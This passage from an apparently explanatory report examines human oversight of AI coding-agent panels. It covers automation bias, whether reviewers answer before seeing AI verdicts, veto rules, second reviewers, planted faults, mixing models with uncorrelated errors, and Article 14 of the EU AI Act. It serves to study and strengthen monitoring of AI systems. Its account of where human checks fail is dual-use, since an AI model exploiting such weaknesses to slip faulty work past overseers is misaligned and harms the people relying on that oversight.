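Asking reviewers to answer first should make them look at the code. It may also make them slower to give up what they find, as students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment were slower to give up answers they had written down.

Some systems in use reverse this order. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, see its rating first and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials change the rating 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners rated as high-risk go on to reoffend.

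Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments on a simulated version of this process. In the first, 150 Spanish adults judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed the same way. A supposed AI system gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. The wrong rating made people less accurate, especially if they saw it before judging. Part of that difference was inevitable because advice cannot affect a verdict that someone has already given. For judging first to help, an overseer also has to stick to that verdict after seeing the advice.

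Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known experiment on this kind of design, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

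| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that force thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. But across all the meals, people were about as accurate with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). The AI was right three quarters of the time, so these figures imply that the forcing designs made people about five percentage points less accurate when it was right. The payment company might accept that trade, because a double charge usually costs more than a delay.

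The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. People also tended to handle wrong suggestions better when they trusted and liked the system less. If the company chose its review screen based on reviewers' preferences, it could easily pick the one that protects them least against wrong suggestions.

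Buçinca and colleagues also report that the forcing designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others. This difference is clear only for choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong is closer to finding a fault. Accuracy on that measure rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

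### Professionals who answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the timing of AI advice on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, and an AI flagged the findings it classified as present. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after answering.

Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. On the findings whose correct answers were most reliable, the radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

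Both groups spent an average of just over three minutes on each image, so answering first did not take extra time. But both had to go through all 33 findings anyway. A code reviewer who currently reads only the agents' summaries would need much longer to form a first opinion.

The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI's advice afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's. They rated the advice useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Some of this resistance was a mistake, because the AI alone was more accurate (94%) than either group (90% and 91%).

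They were also less likely to check with a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. When they had found something the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. This firmness would help a payment reviewer who has found the double charge and then sees five agents approve the payment. It would do harm if the reviewer had missed the double charge and recorded an approval before seeing one agent object.

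Newer tests do not settle which order is better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

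This result is weak evidence for showing an overseer the AI's answer first. The AI alone scored higher than any group of physicians, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The trial did not test whether the physicians could catch planted mistakes.

The trial also found a drawback to answering first. Physicians who did so pasted their answers into the system, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them, which made its second opinion less independent. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had answered first. If the payment company adopts this order, it should hide the reviewer's verdict from the agents as well as the agents' verdicts from the reviewer.

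*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. It reports that an AI check after they had done their own marking improved their counts about four times as much as AI help from the start. But the timing made no overall difference to whether they marked the right events, and many participants preferred AI help from the start.

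### Where a first answer is not enough

Recording an answer before seeing any advice gives people only limited protection against a unanimous panel. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all did this, but still kept only 21% to 42% of their correct answers when three advisers were unanimously wrong. Many people in Lee and Lee's group conversations also changed sides on a factual statement after recording a view. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the first answer, so people might have yielded even more without it.

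The radiologists were much less likely to change their minds, perhaps because they read X-rays every day and only one system disagreed with them. A code reviewer has similar expertise but faces five agents, so neither result reliably predicts how often the reviewer would give in.

A company could go further and never show people the AI's verdict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated this with ten existing datasets. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, makes the decision. This arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice.

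However, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received wrong advice after judging correctly kept their own answer 80% of the time. People often make mistakes on the same cases as an AI, so a second person may overrule a correct objection. The arrangement did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and the second person usually supported its correct answers. For a company that mainly wants to catch the AI's errors, the lower accuracy on those cases matters more than the average.

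Requiring a first answer on every change also adds work for reviewers who already have too many changes to read. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a theoretical model, finds that it is better to require independent work only on flagged cases, if a warning sign that takes no extra work to obtain can identify in advance where the AI is weak. Disagreement among the agents would be a poor warning sign, because it does not appear when they all make the same mistake. The payment company could instead require a first answer on every change to how it charges customers, plus a random sample of other changes.

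In the same model, letting the AI lead can leave people worse at working independently. In one example, following the AI scores 0.800, while working independently scores 0.849 for people who have been practising on their own but only 0.780 for those whose previous work the AI led. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. A reviewer who has approved the agents' verdicts for a year may struggle to form a first opinion of their own.

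### Second opinions on every case

Showing an objection next to the approvals reminds the reviewer that the panel could be wrong. If objections appear on most changes, however, the reviewer may learn to ignore them or start rejecting sound code. The film-review experiments by Lu and colleagues provide some evidence on this risk, because some of the workers whose opinions they showed disagreed with the AI most of the time:

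| Workers who gave the second opinion | Disagreed when the AI was right | Disagreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI most often | 18% | 40% |
| Agreed about half the time | 49% | 53% |
| Agreed least often | 69% | 73% |

An objection from the first group was a useful warning because it was more than twice as likely when the AI was wrong as when it was right. An objection from the last group gave almost no indication of whether the AI was wrong, but participants reacted about equally strongly to both. At least over 20 reviews, they did not ignore frequent dissent, so uninformative objections made them less willing to follow good advice.

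People who saw the best second opinions, those from the workers who agreed with the AI most often, followed its wrong answers 12 percentage points less often but also rejected its right answers 6 points more often. At those rates, these second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time.

Coding agents are probably right far more often than that. If 40 of every 1,000 changes at the company were faulty and its reviewers reacted the same way, they would block about five more faulty changes and 59 more sound ones. This would be worthwhile only if approving a faulty change did at least 12 times as much harm as delaying a sound one.

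There is good reason to doubt that professionals would react the same way. The film reviews were nearly 300 words each, and reading all 20 properly would take most people more than 20 minutes, but the median participant in the first experiment finished in about three minutes. Many participants must have skimmed the reviews and relied on the two opinions. A reviewer who had read the retry code would be better able to judge whether an objection made sense.

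Letting people request a second opinion did not clearly reduce how often they followed the AI's wrong answers. Only about a third of those who had the option used it, and they asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people without the option, but this group had only 31 people. Among everyone who had the option, the drop in following wrong answers was not significant, but people rejected the AI's right answers significantly more often.

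### Assigned and sincere dissent

Similar agents may rarely disagree, so a company might tell one of them to act as a devil's advocate and argue against every approval. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than those who faced an assigned one. In related work, assigned dissent tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held. These experiments measured the quality of people's thinking, and better thinking may not lead to catching more faults.

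Bayes' rule suggests one reason why assigned dissent should persuade less. An agent that objects to every change is as likely to object to a sound one as to a faulty one, so its objection alone doesn't alter the odds that the change is faulty. The content of the objection can still be useful. A general warning about late bank messages could appear on almost any payment change, but a test in which the customer is charged twice is evidence of a fault even if the company told the agent to look for problems.

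Sincerity is hard to define for an AI agent, but the practical equivalent is an agent that reviews the code separately and objects only when it finds something wrong. If the company also wants a devil's advocate, it could show the reviewer that agent's objection only when the agent produces a failing test. That should reduce needless rejections, although faults that are hard to test for would get through. The evidence for using an AI devil's advocate on a review panel is mostly indirect. In the film-review experiments, when workers disagreed with the AI, people heeded the workers about 70% of the time, whether or not the AI was right. That is a reason not to have the devil's advocate object every time.

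Dissent that arises naturally does not always help either. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants became more accurate after seeing advice from five advisers when one of them dissented, but not when they split three to two. The researchers suggest highlighting minority views, setting out the advisers' reasons for easy comparison, or having the AIs debate and then summarise the arguments. They tested none of these suggestions and warn that filtering out too much disagreement could increase overreliance.

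### Tallies, merged reports and shared origins

A line that reads "5 of 5 agents approve" gives the reviewer a simple signal to follow without reading the reports. The veterinary experiment provides indirect evidence of how strong such a signal can be. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle when it reached 60%. A finding at 59% is hardly less likely than one at 60%, so a sudden jump in reporting at 60% would suggest that the triangle itself influenced what was reported.

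Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered first reported 25% and 40%. They had given almost all their answers before they saw a triangle, so most of their 15-point jump must have come from differences between the findings. Subtracting those 15 points from the other group's 28-point jump leaves 13 points as a rough estimate of the triangle's effect.

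The payment company could show the agents' reports but hold back the count until the reviewer has decided. Lee and Lee propose, but did not test, delaying signals of agreement in this way or asking for a short justification when someone's confidence rises quickly. Hiding the count may achieve little if the reports stay visible, since the reviewer can easily count the five reports.

The timing of approvals could also matter. On the factual statement, people who watched the agents begin to disagree with them one by one ended up more confident in their answers than those who faced a single dissenter throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. If so, approvals could be more persuasive when they appear one after another than when they appear all at once, though the experiment did not compare the two ways of showing them.

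Cloudflare merges its agents' outputs into one report, so the reviewer sees no tally of how many agents agree. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants yielded less to one wrong adviser than to three who agreed, so presenting three agents as one might reduce yielding. But the cases were different, and a merged report could contain more arguments than a single adviser gave.

Merging can also hide the objection the reviewer most needs to see. In the test on Colombian law, when the majority vote was wrong, at least one model usually had the right answer. A merged report should therefore list every serious objection with the agent that raised it. Everett and colleagues used a similar display that showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with brief arguments for and against. Everyone in the trial could see this display, so its separate effect is unknown.

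Lee and Lee also propose telling people whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and marking evidence that several agents repeat. Showing shared origins should help a reviewer who would otherwise treat five approvals as five independent checks. A related proposal is to stop agents from revising a verdict merely because other agents disagree.

But reviewers may find such information hard to use. Participants in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues made only crude use of a chart of each adviser's accuracy, and shared error is harder to understand than accuracy. A simpler display would show what percentage of the changes approved by all five agents later proved faulty. To test it, the company could show this figure to a random half of its reviewers, then compare how many faulty changes each half blocked and how many sound ones it delayed.

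## Second reviewers, veto power and planted errors

A better review screen can help the payment company only if the reviewer's objection can stop a change. That depends on how the company combines the reviewer's verdict with the agents' verdicts.

### A vote or a veto

If the company counts the reviewer as a sixth member of the panel and follows the majority, a change that all five agents approve passes five to one over the reviewer's objection. The reviewer's vote can affect the outcome only when the agents split three to two, and then it can only produce a tie. Under this rule, the catch rate for faults that every agent misses is zero, however skilled and independent the reviewer is.

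Extra votes would help only if the reviewer had more than five, enough to outvote the whole panel. A veto is simpler, and it lets the reviewer block a change without letting them force one through against the agents' objections. A weaker option is a right to escalate, where an objection pauses the change until a colleague has looked at it or someone has run a test.

A veto wastes time whenever the reviewer is wrong. Suppose all five agents have approved 1,000 changes, ten of them faulty. A reviewer who catches 40% of the faulty changes and objects to 3% of the sound ones would block four faulty changes and about 30 sound ones. If each objection takes two hours to settle, the company spends 68 hours to stop four faults, or 17 hours per fault, plus the time spent reading the code. That is worthwhile if a fault charges thousands of customers twice, but not if it misaligns a button.

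In this example, nearly nine out of ten objections are mistaken, even though the reviewer is doing useful work. A manager who looks only at that proportion may pressure the reviewer to object less.

A little extra work can also discourage objections. In an experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an AI error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. A review tool that requires one click to approve a change but a written justification to block it may have the same effect. The company could ask the reviewer only to mark suspicious lines and leave the repair to someone else.

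Escalation would remove some false alarms before they cause long delays. But if the colleague rejected the agents' wrong answers only 47% of the time, like the second person in the simulation by Berger and colleagues, about two of the four faults that the payment reviewer caught would still go through. An engineer who knew what the reviewer suspected would probably do better, and a failing test would confirm the fault.

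### What a second reviewer adds

The company could instead have a second person read every change. If each reviewer catches 40% of faulty changes and they err independently, both miss a fault 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so together they catch 64%. If the second reviewer always follows the first, they still catch 40%. If the second reviewer follows the first on half the changes and judges the rest independently, they catch 52%.

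The benefit also depends on whose objection counts. For the same 1,000 changes:

| Arrangement | Faulty changes blocked, of 10 | Sound changes blocked, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4 | 30 |
| Two independent reviewers, either can block | 6.4 | 59 |
| Two reviewers, the second always follows the first | 4 | 30 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must object | 1.6 | 1 |

Requiring both reviewers to object nearly eliminates false alarms, but the pair then catches fewer faults than one person would.

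*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports results close to the 40% and 64% in this example. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team and could not see their partner's marks. The computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the results afterwards.

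People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and the pairs found 70.9%. Two people from the solo group, working independently, would together have found about 64%. The pairs did slightly better because their members each found a few more targets than the solo inspectors, though that difference could be due to chance. The pairs also spent almost twice as long on each image and made 3.0 false alarms over the session, compared with 1.6 for the solo inspectors.

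In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they thought came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. The marks were always correct until the last quarter of the session, when they stopped appearing. The second inspectors then found about a third of the unmarked targets, not significantly fewer than people working alone. Seeing their partner's marks seems to have made them faster without clearly making them worse at finding targets. But in an earlier experiment that Cymek cites, people also had other tasks, and the second inspectors checked much less once they could see a reliable partner's ratings. A code reviewer with eleven other changes waiting is closer to that situation.

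Pairs who share a screen have gained much less. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, gave the simulated flight task with the imperfect aid to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If two partners each missed 1.85 events independently, the pair should miss only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have detected a gap that large. Pairs also followed wrong instructions as often as individuals did. The multiplication problems may have kept the second student from helping much, although real co-pilots also have other work.

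In a companion study of professional pilots, published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. According to Skitka, the study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it shows that having a second pilot does not eliminate the errors, but not whether it reduces them.

One reason for such results is social loafing, or putting less effort into a task when others share it. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people checked an automated system alone or with a partner, alongside other tasks. Those who expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than those of a person working alone.

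Loafing of that size would not always cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If two people who would each catch 40% of faults alone caught 25% fewer when paired, each would catch 30%, and together they would catch 51% if their misses were independent. Loafing alone would wipe out the gain only if each person caught about 89% or more when working alone. A second reviewer, even a somewhat lazy one, is therefore worth more when one person is less likely to find the fault.

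Cymek's inspectors also expected to be evaluated only jointly, but they did not reduce their effort. It probably helped that they searched separately and had nothing else to do. The payment company should therefore have its second reviewer read the code without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. It should also hide the agents' approvals from both reviewers, because seeing "5 of 5 agents approve" can lead them to make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other.

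### Accountability for accuracy

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who expected individual feedback on their performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than one person did. This suggests keeping a record of the faults each reviewer catches and misses.

Telling people that they are responsible has had less consistent results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots in a flight simulation accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which showing people several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score helped, but reminding them that the final decision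 was theirs did not.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a clearer effect of accountability among 52 students doing a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time misidentified more targets than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

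The results may be mixed because professionals already feel responsible, so a reminder adds little, whereas expecting to see their own results gives them a reason to check. None of these experiments directly compared reminding people of their responsibility with telling them they would see their results.

The mistakes a company counts also affect how reviewers decide. Reviewers will learn to approve if they answer only for late releases, and to block if they answer only for missed faults. A fair score would include both unnecessary delays and missed faults, weighted by the harm they cause. To calculate it, the company needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

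### Planted errors

Airports plant such cases with a system called threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, they examine the bag again without the fake image, in case it also contains a real threat.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Compared with the average pass rate of 79%,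 those screeners would pass about 85% of the time.

The planted images were easier to detect than the real items, so a screener's score overstates how many real threats they would find. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Some showed threats in places that terrorists would avoid because they are easy to search, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

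Measuring one person reliably takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job, which required 159 to 324 images. The number of images needed grew over the years as nearly all screeners came to score highly, which made them harder to tell apart. If a code reviewer handles 400 changes a month and the company plants faults in 3% of them, the reviewer would take more than eight months to see 100 planted faults.

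The company could find out much more quickly whether the panel sways reviewers in general, because it can pool their results. It could plant the same faults for everyone and show the five approvals to only a random half of the reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of the faults when the approvals are hidden and 40% when they are visible. With only 25 reviews in each group, the margin of error on that 35-point difference would be about 26 points, so the company could be fairly confident that seeing the approvals made reviewers miss more faults. To have a good chance of detecting a ten-point drop, it would need more than 300 reviews in each group.

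Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that rarity alone can raise the share missed from 10% to 30–40%. If agents filter out most faults before a person looks, the remaining faults will be rare.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted targets as a remedy. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers and feedback helped students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. It made no significant difference whether the extra displays came all at once or were scattered through the session.

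Other evidence on false alarms is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms.

The planted faults need to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both a T and an O, the students improved most on whichever letter appeared more often among the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that they had begun to look towards shapes with features similar to that letter's, without examining more of the display. So planting misspelt variable names would probably do little to help a reviewer notice a double charge. The payment company could take old faults that all five agents missed and rewrite them to fit new code. It would have to check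 that all five still approve the faulty code, and remove the faults before release.

The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone. If reviewers learned to recognise planted faults, they might stop expecting real ones. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no planted threat. Airports therefore still need covert tests.

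Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which telling people after each case whether they had been right made them more reluctant to report a rare target, because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. The company should tell reviewers which planted and real faults they missed, but not congratulate them every time they approve a sound change.

### Panels built from different models

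The company can also choose models that fail on different changes, which leaves fewer faults that only a person could catch. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share far fewer errors with small open models than with one another, so a less accurate model may be a better addition to a panel than another leading one.

Suppose a leading model misjudges 10% of changes and a small one misjudges 30%, whether the changes are sound or faulty. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ both misjudge a change is:

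p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two leading models with a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both approve a faulty change is 0.010 + 0.050, or 6.0%. For one leading and one small model with a correlation of 0.07, it is 0.030 + 0.010, or 4.0%. The second pair would approve a third fewer faulty changes, although the small model makes three times as many mistakes as a leading one.

The mixed panel would also raise more false alarms. At least one of its models would object to 36% of sound changes, compared with 14% for the two leading models. If every objection blocked a change, the company would soon abandon the small model. It could instead use that model's objections to decide which changes need the most careful human reading. Hossain and colleagues measured these correlations on a different task, so the company would have to measure them again on its own code.

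Different models can still make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading comment or work from the same incomplete specification. A reviewer who knows that the agents come from five companies also has more reason to believe them, and so may yield more often when they are all wrong. None of the experiments described earlier on human conformity to AI panels varied how different the underlying models were, so the size of this effect is unknown.

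### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A tool that reviews payment code would probably not count as high-risk, but the article shows what lawmakers expect of an overseer.

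The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and stop it. The article also gives the overseer the power to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation. This power is close to a veto and would be hard to reconcile with a rule that lets five systems outvote their overseer.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which it calls automation bias. Judging by the crew experiment, awareness helps with only part of the problem. Students taught about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify"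 beside each one significantly reduced either kind of error.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Either person can therefore stop a false match, as in the arrangement that catches 64% of faults in the earlier example. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

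The word "separately" suggests that the second person should do more than countersign. But the article does not specify whether that person may see the first one's verdict, and Cymek's two experiments differed on this point. Both people also see the system's proposed match, so they could make the same mistake even without consulting each other.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including biometric identification. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028.

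Article 14 is written as if the overseer faces one system at a time, and it does not cover several systems that agree. It does not address whether they share a model or tend to make the same mistakes, or whether the overseer should see their verdicts before reaching one. It also does not require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseer stops. A bank could give a loan officer the power to override each of five credit-scoring systems without finding out whether the officer uses that power when all five are wrong.
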